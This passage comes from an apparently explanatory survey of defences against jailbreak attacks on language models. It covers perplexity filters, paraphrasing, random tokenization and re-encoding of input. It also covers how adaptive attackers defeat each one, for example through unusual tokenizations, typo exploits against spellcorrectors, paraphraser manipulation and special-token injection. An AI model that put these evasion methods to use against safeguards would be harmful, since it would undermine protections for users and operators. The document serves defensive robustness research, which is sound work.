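| Random tokenization | 52% | 52% | answers about 8% to 12% worse |
| Same requests without the attack | 5% | 31% | none |

The filter measures how surprising a model finds the prompt. It rejects a prompt of n tokens if

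−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | tokens before i) > T.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold T to the highest score among ordinary harmful requests. The added text was gibberish and scored far above T. A second version checks ten tokens at a time so that it doesn't miss a short strange passage inside a long normal one. Averaged over five models, the first version flagged 6% of harmless requests and the second flagged 9%.

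A filter that rejects surprising text works against the goal of tolerating noise, because misspellings also make text surprising. Someone who types badly would have more requests rejected. Jain and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts to another defence, such as paraphrasing, instead of refusing to answer them.

Paraphrasing works because the rewritten request rarely contains the exact tokens the attack depends on. On the two models in the table, it reduced the attack success rate to roughly what it was for the same requests without the attack. It made little difference on a third model, Alpaca, which answered 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Quality fell partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered a request instead of paraphrasing it.

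Random tokenization keeps the wording and applies the method of Provilkov and colleagues when the model is in use, not during training. It disrupted the attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco but raised the success rate of attacks on Falcon from 70% to 78%. It also raised the share of harmful requests containing no attack that Vicuna answered, from 6% to 11%. This fits the later finding by Wolf and colleagues that a model's internal signal for refusing is weaker under random tokenizations. Jain and colleagues had speculated that training on varied tokenizations would solve the problem. Wolf and colleagues largely solved it with consistency training, with some loss of accuracy on benchmarks.

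### Re-encoding text on arrival

Attacks that choose an unusual tokenization are much simpler to prevent. If a service accepts only text and runs its own tokenizer, the model always receives the canonical tokenization. An attacker who wants the model to read "young" as y / oung can send only the letters, which the tokenizer turns into the single token "young". A service that accepts token sequences can convert them to text and tokenize them again.

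This step removes the threat completely without reducing clean accuracy. It would restore all the accuracy lost on the letter puzzles that Steger and colleagues attacked in this way, because the attack never changed the text.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness research, points out that hosted models usually work this way. Users also can't control how the service joins their messages into one text. Many attack programs choose tokens directly, and some of the sequences they find can't be produced by typing text. Earlier tools checked for this only in the added part of a prompt, but its first letters may merge with the words before it when the service tokenizes the whole conversation. Success rates for sequences that can't be typed overstate the danger to a hosted model.

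The protection has three limits:

- **Open weights.** Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can give it any tokens they like. Training the model to behave consistently, as Wolf and colleagues did, still helps there. But Jain and colleagues note that a person with the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which makes an attack unnecessary.
- **Reserved tokens.** Models use special tokens to mark, for instance, where a user's message begins, and ordinary text can sometimes produce them. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports that 27.3% of its test inputs did so without a defence, and 5.1% with an existing safeguard. Its modified tokenizer reduced this to zero and left the tokens of normal prompts unchanged.
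- **Changed text.** Re-encoding does nothing about typos, look-alike letters or synonyms.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Each cleaning step also adds a component that someone can attack. If a corrector always changes "aut" to "at", a person who knows this can misspell "aunt" as "aut", and the model will receive "at" instead. A collection of typos that fooled the model before the corrector was added may not include such a case. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) makes the general point that an attacker can learn where a defence fails, while a fixed set of prompts never adjusts to how the defence responds.

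Like voting, cleaning can make an attack program fail without removing the weakness it was searching for. Jain and colleagues therefore tested attackers who knew about each defence. Those who tried to get past the perplexity filter lost most of their success, because the programs of the time struggled to produce text that was both fluent and effective. An attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model could defeat paraphrasing more easily, by making the model output the harmful text unchanged.

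Jain and colleagues argue that giving attackers full access is too strict a test for a commercial service, which keeps its models secret. Attacks on language models also took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, so a defence that required even more could be useful even if attackers could break it. Later results weaken this argument. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), attackers who saw only a system's responses raised their average success rate on one model from 21.7% to 41.8% by adapting their attacks.

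Ordinary typos don't change in response to a spellchecker, so a fixed test is enough for noise. The test needs to contain mistakes like those real users make, and to measure how often the cleaning damages correct text.
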